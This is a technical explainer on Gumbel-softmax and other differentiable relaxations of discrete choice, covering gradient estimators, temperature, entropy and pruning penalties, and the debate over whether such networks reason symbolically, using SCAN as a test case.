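# Gumbel-softmax and other differentiable relaxations of discrete choice, and whether they give neural networks symbolic reasoning

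## Discrete choices, symbols and the question at issue

Gumbel-softmax is a method for training neural networks that have to pick one option from a finite set, such as a word, an operation or a memory slot. Jang, Gu and Poole (2017), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, developed it independently. Like other differentiable relaxations, it trains the network on a smooth blend of all the options, and this blend usually moves closer to a single option as training goes on. Once every choice has narrowed to one option, the network can look a lot like a computer program that, for example, multiplies two numbers and compares the result with a third. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to symbolic reasoning of the kind found in a program or a logical proof. Some hold that it does, some that symbolic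 reasoning should run exactly and without any relaxation, and some that ordinary networks learn the symbols they need with no discrete parts built in.

### Why gradient descent cannot follow a hard choice

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight increases slightly. Gradient descent computes the gradient, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for thousands of steps. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backwards from the loss through each part of the formula, so every part needs a usable slope.

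A hard choice, the selection of exactly one option, has no useful gradient. Suppose a network receives the numbers 3 and 2 and must apply addition, multiplication or subtraction, which would give 5, 6 or 1. The correct answer is 6. The network assigns each operation a score, or logit: 2 for addition, 1 for multiplication and 0 for subtraction. The argmax function selects the highest score and writes the result as a one-hot vector, a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, here (1, 0, 0). The network therefore adds and outputs 5, for a squared error of 1. If the logit of multiplication rises from 1 to 1.01, or even to 1.99, the network still chooses addition, and the output and loss stay the same. Every entry of the gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves the logits unchanged even though the answer is wrong. Raising the logit of multiplication just past 2 would change the output to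 6 and reduce the loss to zero, but the gradient gives no indication of this. Maddison and colleagues state the general case, that the derivative of argmax is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between choices, where it is undefined.

A soft choice uses all the options at once, each with a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The usual way to get them is the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

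w_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of option i. In the example the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is the weighted mixture of the three results, 4.88. The loss is 1.24, slightly worse than before. But it now has a slope.

| Operation | Result | Logit | Hard choice | Soft choice | Slope of the loss (soft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
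| Multiplication | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.61 |
| Subtraction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | +0.78 |

A negative slope means that raising the logit lowers the loss. Gradient descent will therefore raise the logit for multiplication most, lower the one for subtraction, and at first slightly raise the one for addition, because addition's result of 5 is still above the current output of 4.88. After enough steps, nearly all the weight is on multiplication.

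A mixture of operations can give the right answer without the network having chosen the right operation. If the correct answer is changed to 5, the network should add, but four fifths of multiplication plus one fifth of subtraction also gives 5 (4.8 plus 0.2). The loss is then zero, so training stops. If the network now has to pick one operation, it multiplies instead of adding. A second training example would expose this blend, which gives 9.8 instead of 7 on 4 and 3, but a network with many choices in a row has many more ways to blend. The difference in performance between a model run with soft choices and the same model run with hard ones is called its discretisation gap. Jang and colleagues trained with soft samples and evaluated with one-hot ones, so their method always risks such a gap.

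With three options, the possible soft choices fill a triangle whose corners are the three hard choices. Argmax jumps from corner to corner. Maddison and colleagues relax the choice by letting it move from the corners into the interior, where gradients exist. Gumbel-softmax does this by adding random noise to the scores, and a temperature setting controls how close to a corner the result lands. Trying every combination of hard choices would avoid the need for a relaxation, but ten choices among three operations already make 59,049 programs.

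### What makes reasoning symbolic

Reasoning with symbols takes much more than picking one option. In this debate a symbol is a discrete token that stands for something, and reasoning with symbols means applying rules to such tokens. The rules have slots, and they work whatever fills them. A standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, is the step from "p and q" to "p". A reasoner that can take this step for one pair of statements can take it for any other pair, because the same mechanical operation detaches the first half each time. The tokens can also be recombined, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" use the same three words with the same meanings and differ only in their arrangement.

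In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* used this to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind. They observed that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. By contrast, a traveller who has memorised a phrase book may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry stands alone. The only explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn could see for systematicity was that the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts, which means that thinking operates on structured symbols.

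In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that someone can build a systematic network. They object that someone can just as well build a network that represents "John loves Mary" and cannot represent "Mary loves John", so the fact that a mind is a network would not explain why every mind is systematic. Some critics have answered that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Others, including Paul Smolensky and David Chalmers, have answered that a network can spread a structured thought over many units and still compute with its parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn also accepted that a network might be the hardware on which a symbolic system runs. A network whose choices are all discrete is an obvious candidate for that role, so their argument cannot by itself settle what Gumbel-softmax achieves.

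### SCAN, a test of recombination

Researchers made systematicity measurable by recasting it as compositional generalisation, which is success on new combinations of familiar parts. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) requires that every basic element in the test set, and every rule for combining elements, appear in training, but that none of the test set's combinations do.

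The SCAN benchmark made the idea popular. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced it, with 20,910 commands in a toy English of 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For instance, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. A small grammar generates all the commands, so each has exactly one right answer, and the experimenter decides which combinations to withhold. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, the standard translation models of the time, with five training runs of each. The best averages were as follows.

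| Split | What training leaves out | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Every longer command that contains "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Every longer command that contains "jump" | 1.2% |

In the best-known split, the "jump" split, the network is trained on "jump" repeatedly, but only on its own, and on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. It then has to carry out "jump twice". A person who knows what "run twice" means would do this without hesitation. Lake and Baroni wrote down the rule that the networks lacked: translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x), where x is a variable that can stand for any command.

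The network probably did much better with "turn left" because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", which showed the network how to use it. JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump". The networks' internal representations fit this account, with "run" close to "look" and "walk" but "jump" nearly unrelated to any other command. Success with "turn left" was still uneven. In the run that Lake and Baroni inspected, the network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Adding longer "jump" commands to the training data helped only gradually, whereas a learner that had found the rule would not need as many as 32. The best model got 38.3% of the remaining commands right after training with 8 of them, and 88.4% with 32.

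Researchers have disputed from the start how much a SCAN score proves. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that the benchmark does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes two things that "systematic" can describe, a network's behaviour and its representations. SCAN measures only behaviour.

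By 2021, several systems with hand-designed symbolic components had already reached 100% on SCAN, according to *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The paper also reports 99.7% on every split from a language model with no extra training. The model's prompt contained 14 worked examples that covered the meaning of the SCAN vocabulary and 8 that showed how to break a long command into short ones. Without those 8, it scored 16.2% on the length split. This is good evidence that a language model can apply such rules when given them, but little evidence about whether it would have found them itself. A system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reached 99.59% after training on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN, but it could consult a library of SCAN patterns at test time.

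Networks that must learn the rules from SCAN's own training examples still do badly. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained plain two-layer Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on the "jump" split. None found the compositional solution under any schedule tested for weight decay, which pushes a network towards smaller weights, although weight decay had produced such a solution on another task. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two language models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and got 12% to 23% on the length split and 69% to 79% on "turn left". Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network scored higher on "turn left", but they had shown it that command far more often than random sampling would have.

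Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, trained small Transformers on over a hundred variants of SCAN while keeping the amount of data roughly constant. With the usual handful of verbs, accuracy on the withheld uses of "jump" was around 0% to 3%. Adding 90 nonsense verbs that behave like "walk" and "run" raised it to as much as 93%, without changing the architecture or adding a discrete choice to it. So a network that fails on SCAN may lack varied training examples rather than symbols, and anyone who credits hard choices with a success on such a test first has to rule out the variety of the training data as the cause.

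### Three tests

The question of whether a network reasons symbolically is too vague to test by experiment, but three narrower questions can be tested. One is whether the program works, and whether people can check it, when its choices are hard, meaning that every soft choice is replaced with its top option. If the network is still accurate when run this way, someone should also be able to read the resulting program and establish what it will do on untried inputs.

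Another question is whether the symbols mean what their labels say. Suppose a SCAN network has an internal token that its designers labelled "left", but the network uses it to mean right, and a later stage swaps the two back. Every answer is correct, but anyone who relies on the labels to read the program will misunderstand it. Hard choices don't prevent this, since a one-hot vector can also stand for something other than what its label says.

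The remaining test is whether the parts can be recombined in commands that are new or longer than any in training. A phrase book would pass the other two tests, because its entries are discrete, anyone can check them, and their labels are accurate. It would fail this one because it has no translation for a sentence that its compilers left out.

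## How Gumbel-softmax makes a choice trainable

A plain soft choice can reach the right answer by blending wrong options. Gumbel-softmax is instead meant for a network that picks a single option at random in each run, using its softmax weights as probabilities. The goal of training is to lower the average loss from these picks. If the probabilities of addition, multiplication and subtraction are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the network adds in 70% of its runs, multiplies in 20% and subtracts in 10%. Subtraction cannot cancel out an error from multiplication, because the two never happen in the same run.

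Let π_i be the probability of option i and f(i) the loss after picking it. The average loss is then

L = Σ_i π_i f(i)

The expected loss changes smoothly with the probabilities of the options, so it has a gradient. But computing that gradient exactly takes one run for every option, or one for every combination of options when the network makes several choices. This is usually too slow for a large network, so training estimates the gradient from a single run. That run includes a random pick, and backpropagation can't pass a gradient through it.

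### Turning chance into added noise

The Gumbel-max trick, which is decades older than Gumbel-softmax, replaces the random pick with an argmax over noisy scores. For each option, the computer draws a number u_i evenly from between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise, g_i = −log(−log u_i). Noise of this kind follows the Gumbel distribution, which comes from the statistics of extreme values. The computer adds the noise to the logarithm of the option's probability and picks the option with the highest total:

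choice = argmax_i (log π_i + g_i)

This picks option i with a probability of exactly π_i. The proof is short. Let E_i = −log u_i. This quantity follows the exponential distribution with rate 1, which describes the waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average. Since g_i = −log E_i, the total for option i equals −log(E_i/π_i), and the highest total belongs to the option with the smallest E_i/π_i. Dividing a waiting time by π_i gives another waiting time, now with rate π_i. So the options behave like alarm clocks with different rates, and the first to ring wins. The probability that clock i rings at time t while all the others are still silent, added up over all times, is

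∫ π_i exp(−π_i t) · Π_{j≠i} exp(−π_j t) dt = π_i ∫ exp(−t) dt = π_i

where t runs from 0 to infinity. The middle step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Maddison and colleagues point out the same link to exponential waiting times.

Suppose the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the noise is (0.2, 1.0, −0.3). The totals are −0.16, −0.61 and −2.60, so the network adds. The corresponding clocks ring at 1.17, 1.84 and 13.5. The noise for multiplication was 0.8 higher than the noise for addition, but it had to be more than 1.25 higher, the logarithm of 0.7/0.2, for the network to multiply instead. A network can use its logits in place of log π_i because the two differ by the same constant for every option.

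The logits and the noise now enter separately. Once the noise is fixed, the choice is an ordinary function of the logits, but that function is still an argmax, which has no useful slope. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) explain in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* why no exact method of this type can work. Each draw has a derivative of zero with probability one, so the average derivative is also zero, even though the gradient of the average loss is not.

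### Softening the argmax

Gumbel-softmax keeps the noise and replaces the argmax with a softmax at temperature τ:

y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

Both research groups published this formula in November 2016. Maddison and colleagues named the distribution Concrete, a contraction of "continuous" and "discrete". With the noise drawn above, the formula gives these samples at three temperatures.

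| Temperature | Addition | Multiplication | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

As τ approaches 0, dividing by it widens the gaps between the totals without limit, and the sample approaches the one-hot vector that the argmax would have given. As τ grows, the divided totals all shrink towards 0 and the weights approach a third each. The temperature never changes which option has the largest weight, because dividing every total by the same positive number preserves their order. So at any temperature, option i has the largest entry in a sample with probability π_i, as Maddison and colleagues prove.

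"The Concrete Distribution" also proves that with n options and a temperature of at most 1/(n − 1), the density of the samples is log-convex, so it can't peak at a blend of all n options. For three options the threshold is 0.5. Above the threshold, samples can cluster around a blend, and the rest of the network can learn to rely on receiving one.

Without the noise, the softmax at a low temperature would output addition every time, and training would never test multiplication. With the noise, multiplication gets the largest weight in a fifth of the runs, however low the temperature is. A low temperature therefore does not make the network choose the same option every time. A network with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 produces nearly one-hot samples at τ = 0.01, but the option with the largest weight varies from run to run. Pushing the probabilities towards a single option takes more training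 or a penalty on uncertainty.

### Why low temperatures make the gradient noisy

The derivative of the softmax shows what a low temperature costs. If z_k is the logit of option k, then

∂y_i/∂z_k = y_i (δ_ik − y_k) / τ

where δ_ik is 1 if i and k are the same option and 0 otherwise. The effect of an option's logit on its own weight is therefore y_i(1 − y_i)/τ. The numerator is close to zero whenever y_i is close to 0 or 1, and dividing by τ makes up for this only when two options are nearly tied.

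In the running example, this slope for addition is 0.24 at τ = 1 and 0.11 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01 it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the network would learn practically nothing from this draw. But if another draw at the same temperature makes addition and its closest rival tie, each has a weight of about one half, and the slope is 1/(4τ), or 25.

The Gumbel distribution determines how often that happens. With a probability of 0.7 for addition and τ = 0.01, about 96% of draws give a slope below 0.01. The other 4% or so contain nearly all of the signal. The average over all draws is still about 0.21, the correct value for a hard choice (0.7 × 0.3), but the standard deviation is around nine times the average. At such a temperature, many training steps change almost nothing, and an occasional step makes a very large change. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) derives bounds on the variance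 that also grow as the temperature falls.

Every part of the network before the choice receives its gradient through this slope, so when the slope is close to zero, all of those parts receive little gradient. *Efficient Learning of Discrete-Continuous Computation Graphs* (2023) reports several experiments in which the Gumbel-softmax saturated and too little gradient reached the earlier components. It proposes keeping τ unchanged and increasing the scale of the noise relative to it. Larger noise more often raises an unlikely option's score close to the highest score, where the slope is large enough for training.

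Raising the temperature makes the gradient estimate smoother and lowers its variance, but increases its bias. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over many draws and the true gradient, and variance measures how widely single draws scatter around that average. The Gumbel-softmax gradient is unbiased for the loss of the softened network but biased for the loss of the network with hard choices (Paulus, Maddison and Krause, 2020, *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*). More draws reduce the variance but not the bias. In the *CO-BED* (2023) experiments on choosing informative treatments, training was visibly unstable at τ = 0.1, while high temperatures could make the model look better during training than it was with hard choices.

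### Setting the temperature

The usual compromise is annealing, which starts warm, so that gradients reach every option, and then cools. Jang and colleagues used the schedule

τ = max(0.5, exp(−rt))

where t counts training steps and r is 0.0001 or 0.00001. At the faster rate, the temperature falls from 1 to its floor of 0.5 in about 7,000 steps. The floor keeps it out of the region where gradients vanish.

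Recent schedules for τ vary widely. In *GeoMotionGPT*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) train a network that translates human movement into a vocabulary of 512 codes for a language model. They hold τ at 0.4 for 300 passes through the data, lower it exponentially to 0.01 over the next 100, and keep it there for the last 100. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers τ along a cosine curve. Its controllers have a small discrete memory and are built for problems in which an agent sees only part of its situation. The network trains on softened samples, and the finished controller uses one-hot ones.

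Annealing may matter less than its popularity suggests. In *CO-BED*, it made training more stable, particularly at low temperatures, but had no significant effect on final performance. Jang and colleagues kept τ at 1 for one of their two main tasks. A third option is to let the network learn the temperature. *SEQ^3* (2019), a system that shortens sentences, tried this, but training had difficulty converging because the learned temperature drifted towards its upper limit. Fixing it at 0.5 worked well.

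### Hard forwards, soft backwards

The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax avoids blends in the forward pass altogether. The network computes the soft sample, rounds it to one-hot and passes only the one-hot vector on. In the backward pass, it uses the derivative of the soft sample as if no rounding had taken place. For the sample (0.58, 0.37, 0.05), later layers receive (1, 0, 0), but the logits get the gradient that belongs to the soft weights. In code this takes one line:

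output = y_hard + y_soft − constant(y_soft)

Here "constant" copies a value, and backpropagation treats the copy as fixed. The two soft terms cancel in the forward pass, so the output is one-hot. Only the middle term contributes a derivative.

With the straight-through step, later layers receive the same kind of input in training as in use, so they cannot come to depend on blends. When Ye and colleagues removed the step from their system, late training became unstable and 323 of the 512 codes went unused. The step is also necessary when a blend has no meaning, for example if the options are moves in a game.

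This introduces a new bias, because the forward and backward passes now use different functions. The bias is easiest to see in the original straight-through estimator, an older method that draws a hard choice in the forward pass and uses the plain softmax weights, without Gumbel noise, in the backward pass. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analysed this estimator.

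In the arithmetic network, the possible results are 5, 6 and 1, and the correct answer is 5. If the network subtracts, its result is 1, its squared error is 16, and the slope of the squared error is −8 per unit of the result. Multiplication would have given a result 5 units higher. The backward pass extends the slope in a straight line, so the predicted change in the loss is −8 × 5 = −40. That would bring the loss to −24, but a squared error can't be negative. The actual change would be −15, which brings the loss to 1. Liu and colleagues prove that at τ = 1, replacing every such difference between two options with its straight-line prediction gives exactly the average straight-through gradient. This gradient is biased because the straight-line predictions ignore the curvature of the loss.

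This error can stall training. If the probabilities of the three operations are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average result is 5 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 5, which is correct, and the average straight-through gradient is zero for all three logits. Yet the network gives a wrong answer in half of its runs. The straight-through estimator can therefore settle on a mix of operations that is right only on average, as a plain soft choice can, even though it makes a hard choice in every forward pass.

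### Estimators that reduce bias or noise

REINFORCE, the oldest method in common use (also called the score-function estimator), has no such bias. It multiplies the loss of the run by the derivative of log π_i for the option i that the network picked, without differentiating through the choice or the rest of the network. This makes options that led to high losses less likely, and it works even if the loss has no gradient, as with the score of a game. But each run shows only how good or bad one option was, and when the network makes several choices, they all add noise to the same loss.

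The table applies three estimators to the stalled example and gives the slope for the logit of subtraction, the worst operation. The exact slope is +1.4, and a positive slope means that gradient descent will lower the logit.

| Estimator | Run picks addition (50%) | Run picks multiplication (40%) | Run picks subtraction (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0 | −0.1 | +14.4 | +1.4 |
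| Straight-through | 0 | −0.8 | +3.2 | 0 |
| ReinMax | 0 | −0.5 | +16.0 | +1.4 |

REINFORCE's gradient estimates are correct on average, but nine runs out of ten give no signal or a slightly wrong one. Straight-through estimates vary much less, but their average is wrong.

Liu and colleagues introduced ReinMax, which corrects the straight-line prediction by averaging the slopes at both ends. Between subtraction and multiplication the slopes are −8 and +2, so their average is −3, and −3 × 5 gives the true change of −15. The corrected prediction is exact for a quadratic loss, and for other losses it is only closer than the straight-line prediction. The correction needs no extra run of the network, but its gradients are noisier than straight-through's, as the table suggests. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured the gradients of a small network during training and found a standard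 deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through.

Gumbel-Rao, by Paulus and colleagues, reduces the variance of the straight-through Gumbel-softmax gradient. Many different noise values lead to the same hard choice, and so to the same forward pass. Gumbel-Rao therefore draws several noise values that lead to the choice made and averages the softmax derivative over them. This lowers the variance without changing the average gradient or requiring extra evaluations of the loss.

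Tucker and colleagues' *REBAR* (2017) reduces the noise in REINFORCE's gradient estimates without adding bias. It subtracts the loss of the Gumbel-softmax version from the loss of the hard choice. The two losses rise and fall together, so most of the noise cancels, and the method then adds back a separate estimate of what the subtraction removed. The survey *Latent Variable Modelling Using Variational Autoencoders* (2022) explains that such an estimator is unbiased at any temperature, so researchers can choose the temperature that gives the least variance. RELAX (2018) extends REBAR by learning the function that it subtracts.

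Sources disagree about whether lowering the temperature τ also removes the bias of straight-through Gumbel-softmax. Wang and Bui write that in practice a smaller τ gives low bias and high variance. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), on fast image generation, attributes the bias to the mismatch between the hard forward choice and the soft backward one and argues that it does not vanish as τ approaches 0. A calculation for a single choice resolves much of this disagreement. At very low temperatures, the gradient comes only from near-ties, where each of the two leading options is chosen about half the time. On average, the method then uses the loss's slopes at both options, exactly as ReinMax does, though ReinMax does not depend on rare near-ties. The bias therefore disappears for quadratic losses but generally remains for others.

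### What the experiments found

Most comparisons train a variational autoencoder on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The autoencoder has two networks, one that compresses an image into a short code and one that reconstructs the image from the code. If the code consists of discrete choices, training has to send gradients through them. The score is a bound on the information needed to describe an image, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and lower is better.

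In the 2016–17 experiments of Jang and colleagues, the code consisted of 20 choices among 10 options each. Gumbel-softmax scored 101.5 nats (lower is better), against 110.6 for the score-function estimator and 110.9 for the original straight-through estimator. The best earlier method, MuProp, scored 107.0, and straight-through Gumbel-softmax did no better, at 107.8. These figures are for one-hot codes, so the soft version's lead did not come from testing it on blends. Maddison and colleagues found that Gumbel-softmax sometimes beat and sometimes lost to VIMCO, a strong relative of REINFORCE that uses several samples at once, but that Gumbel-softmax was easier to program.

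Paulus and colleagues repeated the autoencoder test in 2020 with 50,000 training steps for every method. REINFORCE with a simple noise correction ended between 121 and 204 nats, depending on the setting, while Gumbel-softmax ended between 92 and 98, where lower is better. The soft version beat all the straight-through ones for choices between two options. With 16 options and large batches, straight-through Gumbel-softmax did better, at 92.6 nats against 94.3.

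In their other task, the network reads short arithmetic expressions, decides in which order to combine the symbols, and predicts the result. On expressions of up to 10 symbols, the accuracy of straight-through Gumbel-softmax fell from 65.8% at τ = 1 to 59.3% at τ = 0.1 and 38.8% at τ = 0.01. Gumbel-Rao with 1,000 noise draws stayed between 66.5% and 67.1% at all three temperatures. Since the two methods have the same average gradient, the drop must come from noise in the gradient estimates. At a well-chosen temperature, Gumbel-Rao improves accuracy by only about one percentage point.

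Newer estimators have improved modestly on these results. When Wang and Bui trained autoencoders with six different code sizes, ReinMax beat straight-through Gumbel-softmax on test images in all six, by 0.6 to 2.7 nats. Two new variants that borrow noise reduction from Gumbel-Rao and REBAR were best in five of the six, but by less than one nat over ReinMax. The least noisy variant did best where each choice had the most options, 16 or 64. Wang and Bui conclude that low bias matters more in small problems and low variance in large ones. However, Gumbel-Rao, which in theory can only improve on straight-through Gumbel-softmax, did much worse with 64 options (113.7 against 106.0). This may be because Wang and Bui followed the public code for Gumbel-Rao, which leaves out part of the derivative.

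The ranking of these methods changes outside autoencoders. Gourevitch and colleagues compared plain straight-through, the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax, ReinMax and their own method, ReDGE, which replaces the Gumbel noise with a short denoising process like those in image generators. One task was to steer a weak Sudoku model that solved 1% of puzzles on its own. ReDGE raised this to 89%, the best older methods reached the mid-80s, and plain straight-through did substantially worse. When they dropped the model and optimised the grid directly, the best methods solved well over 90%, but ReDGE and Gumbel-softmax lagged behind. In generating images to match a text, plain straight-through was among the best methods and ReinMax was the worst. ReDGE still has the basic trade-off, since its gradients provably vanish as its samples get closer to discrete.

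A toy problem in the same paper may explain why rankings are so unstable. Plain straight-through failed on it, as it had in earlier studies. Gourevitch and colleagues then rewrote the loss so that it kept the same value for every hard choice and changed only for blends, and straight-through became the best method. In the arithmetic example, the equivalent step is to mix the three squared errors instead of the three results, which makes the straight-through gradient correct on average. An estimator's benchmark score therefore depends as much on how the designer extended the loss to blends as on the estimator itself.

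### Current practice and the exact alternative

No single estimator is standard in work from 2025 and 2026. Gumbel-softmax and its straight-through version remain common in applied work, as in *GeoMotionGPT* and the finite-state controllers, probably because they take a line or two of code and need little beyond a temperature. ReinMax is a stronger default in autoencoders and seems worth trying elsewhere, since it adds almost no overhead. REINFORCE is still used in reinforcement learning, where a reward often has no gradient. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to train an agent that picks one of several expert networks at each step. The agent also has a secondary penalty on switching experts, which needs a soft gradient. Straight-through and Gumbel-softmax performed almost equally in that role, with the agent succeeding in 93.8% and 93.6% of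 tasks respectively.

Maddison and colleagues advise that summing over the options exactly, where feasible, "will always be a better choice" than their own method. The sum has neither bias nor sampling noise from the choice. *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) uses such a sum for an agent that chooses among a few component strategies. It keeps Gumbel-softmax as an alternative, for which a fixed temperature of 1 worked well.

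Jang and colleagues compared Gumbel-softmax with the exact sum on a digit classifier trained with few labelled examples. The exact sum reached 92.6% accuracy, Gumbel-softmax 92.4% and the straight-through version 93.6%, so the approximation did not harm classification, although the exact sum had the better bound by about 3 nats. Gumbel-softmax trained twice as fast as the exact sum with 10 classes and 9.9 times as fast with 100. The speedup is rarely worth the bias for a single choice among a few options, but in a program with many choices in a row, the exact sum is infeasible unless the structure of the problem allows a shortcut.

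## How entropy and pruning penalties make choices near-deterministic

A low temperature makes each Gumbel-softmax sample nearly one-hot but leaves the choice random. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for addition, multiplication and subtraction, two runs on the same input agree on the operation only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). The choice becomes repeatable when the logits are so far apart that adding noise rarely changes which one is highest. For probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the logit for addition must exceed the logit for multiplication by 4.6 instead of 1.25, and two runs then agree 96% of the time.

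Dropping the noise after training and always taking the top option also makes the choice repeatable, but the result may be a program the network rarely ran during training. Suppose a network makes ten independent choices, each with a probability of 0.7 for the top option. It takes the top option in all ten in fewer than 3% of runs, so the rest of the network has mostly adapted to other programs. If the probability is 0.98, it does so in 82% of runs. Designers therefore add penalties that push the probabilities towards 0 or 1 during training.

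### The entropy penalty

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is:

H(π) = −Σ_i π_i log π_i

Entropy is zero when one option has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n options are equally likely.

| Probabilities | Entropy of the probabilities (nats) | Two runs agree | Average entropy of a sample at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.10 | 33% | 0.011 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 54% | 0.008 |
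| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 96% | 0.001 |

The last column applies the same formula to the weights in a Gumbel-softmax sample. At this temperature, samples put almost all their weight on one option even when the three options are equally likely.

An entropy penalty adds λH(π) to the loss, where λ sets its strength. Its slope for the logit of option k is

∂H/∂z_k = −π_k (log π_k + H)

For the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the slopes are −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15, so gradient descent raises the logit of addition and lowers the other two. In general, the penalty raises the logit of any option with a probability above exp(−H), here 0.45, and lowers the logits of options below it. If all the options are equally likely, every slope is zero and the penalty has no effect until something else makes the probabilities unequal.

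### Lock-in and collapse

This formula doesn't depend on which option is correct, so the penalty strengthens whichever option is ahead, and early in training that may be the wrong one. In the first example of a soft choice, the logits were 2, 1 and 0, with addition ahead, but multiplication was correct. The slopes of the task loss were −0.17 for addition and −0.61 for multiplication, so training without a penalty closes the gap. The slopes of the entropy were −0.28 and +0.14. If λ is greater than about 1.03, the penalty outweighs the task loss and addition's lead grows from the first step.

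Once subtraction has dropped out, a lead of 2/λ for addition is always enough for the penalty to outweigh the task loss. With λ = 0.1, the wrong operation would need a lead of about 20, which is unlikely early in training, but with λ = 1, a lead of 1.7 is enough. The usual remedy is to start with no penalty and increase it as the task loss separates the options. *Symbolic-KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) does this in a network that builds formulas from a library of functions. In its experiments with differential equations, it also gives the choices a lower learning rate than the rest of the network, so that the other parameters can adapt before the choices settle.

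Collapse is a different failure, and it affects choices that depend on the input. A network that should add for some inputs and multiply for others can bring its entropy to zero by adding every time. To prevent this, the penalty can reward variety over a batch of inputs while it punishes uncertainty on each one:

penalty = λ [average of H(π(x)) − H(average of π(x))]

Both averages run over the inputs x in the batch. Suppose three inputs each need a different operation. A network that always adds has zero entropy on each input and over the batch, so the penalty is 0. A network that is certain of a different operation for each input also has zero entropy per input, but its batch entropy is log 3, so the penalty is −1.10λ. The expression in brackets is the negative of the mutual information between input and choice, which measures how much the input determines the choice. The batch term can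 do harm if the right choices are very uneven. If 95% of the inputs need addition, the network can lower the penalty by using the other operations too often.

Faroughi and colleagues use another kind of variety term. Each unit in their network has several candidate connections, each of which chooses a function. For every pair of connections, the term multiplies their two weights for each function and sums the products. Two connections that both choose sine add 1 to the penalty, while a sine and a cosine add nothing.

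"Entropy regularisation" can also mean rewarding entropy instead of penalising it, as it usually does in reinforcement learning, where the aim is to keep an agent exploring. The objective that Jang and colleagues use for unlabelled digits likewise rewards the entropy of the class choice. They also describe a learned temperature as a form of entropy regularisation, because it adjusts the confidence of the samples, meaning how close each one is to one-hot. Learning the temperature does not by itself separate the logits.

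### Charging for every part in use

A pruning penalty increases the loss for each connection, option or component that the network keeps. The oldest common form, L1, adds up the absolute values of the weights. Suppose the task loss for one weight w is (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. Adding an L1 penalty of |w| moves the minimum to w = 2.5, so the penalty shrinks useful weights as well as useless ones.

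The L0 penalty counts the nonzero weights and adds the same amount for each, whatever its size. With a penalty of 1 per weight, the weight in the example stays at exactly 3, because removing it would raise the error by 9. A weight whose best value is 0.4 is set to zero, since that raises the error by only 0.16. But the count has no useful gradient, and searching for the best weights to keep is impractical in a large network because n weights have 2ⁿ possible subsets.

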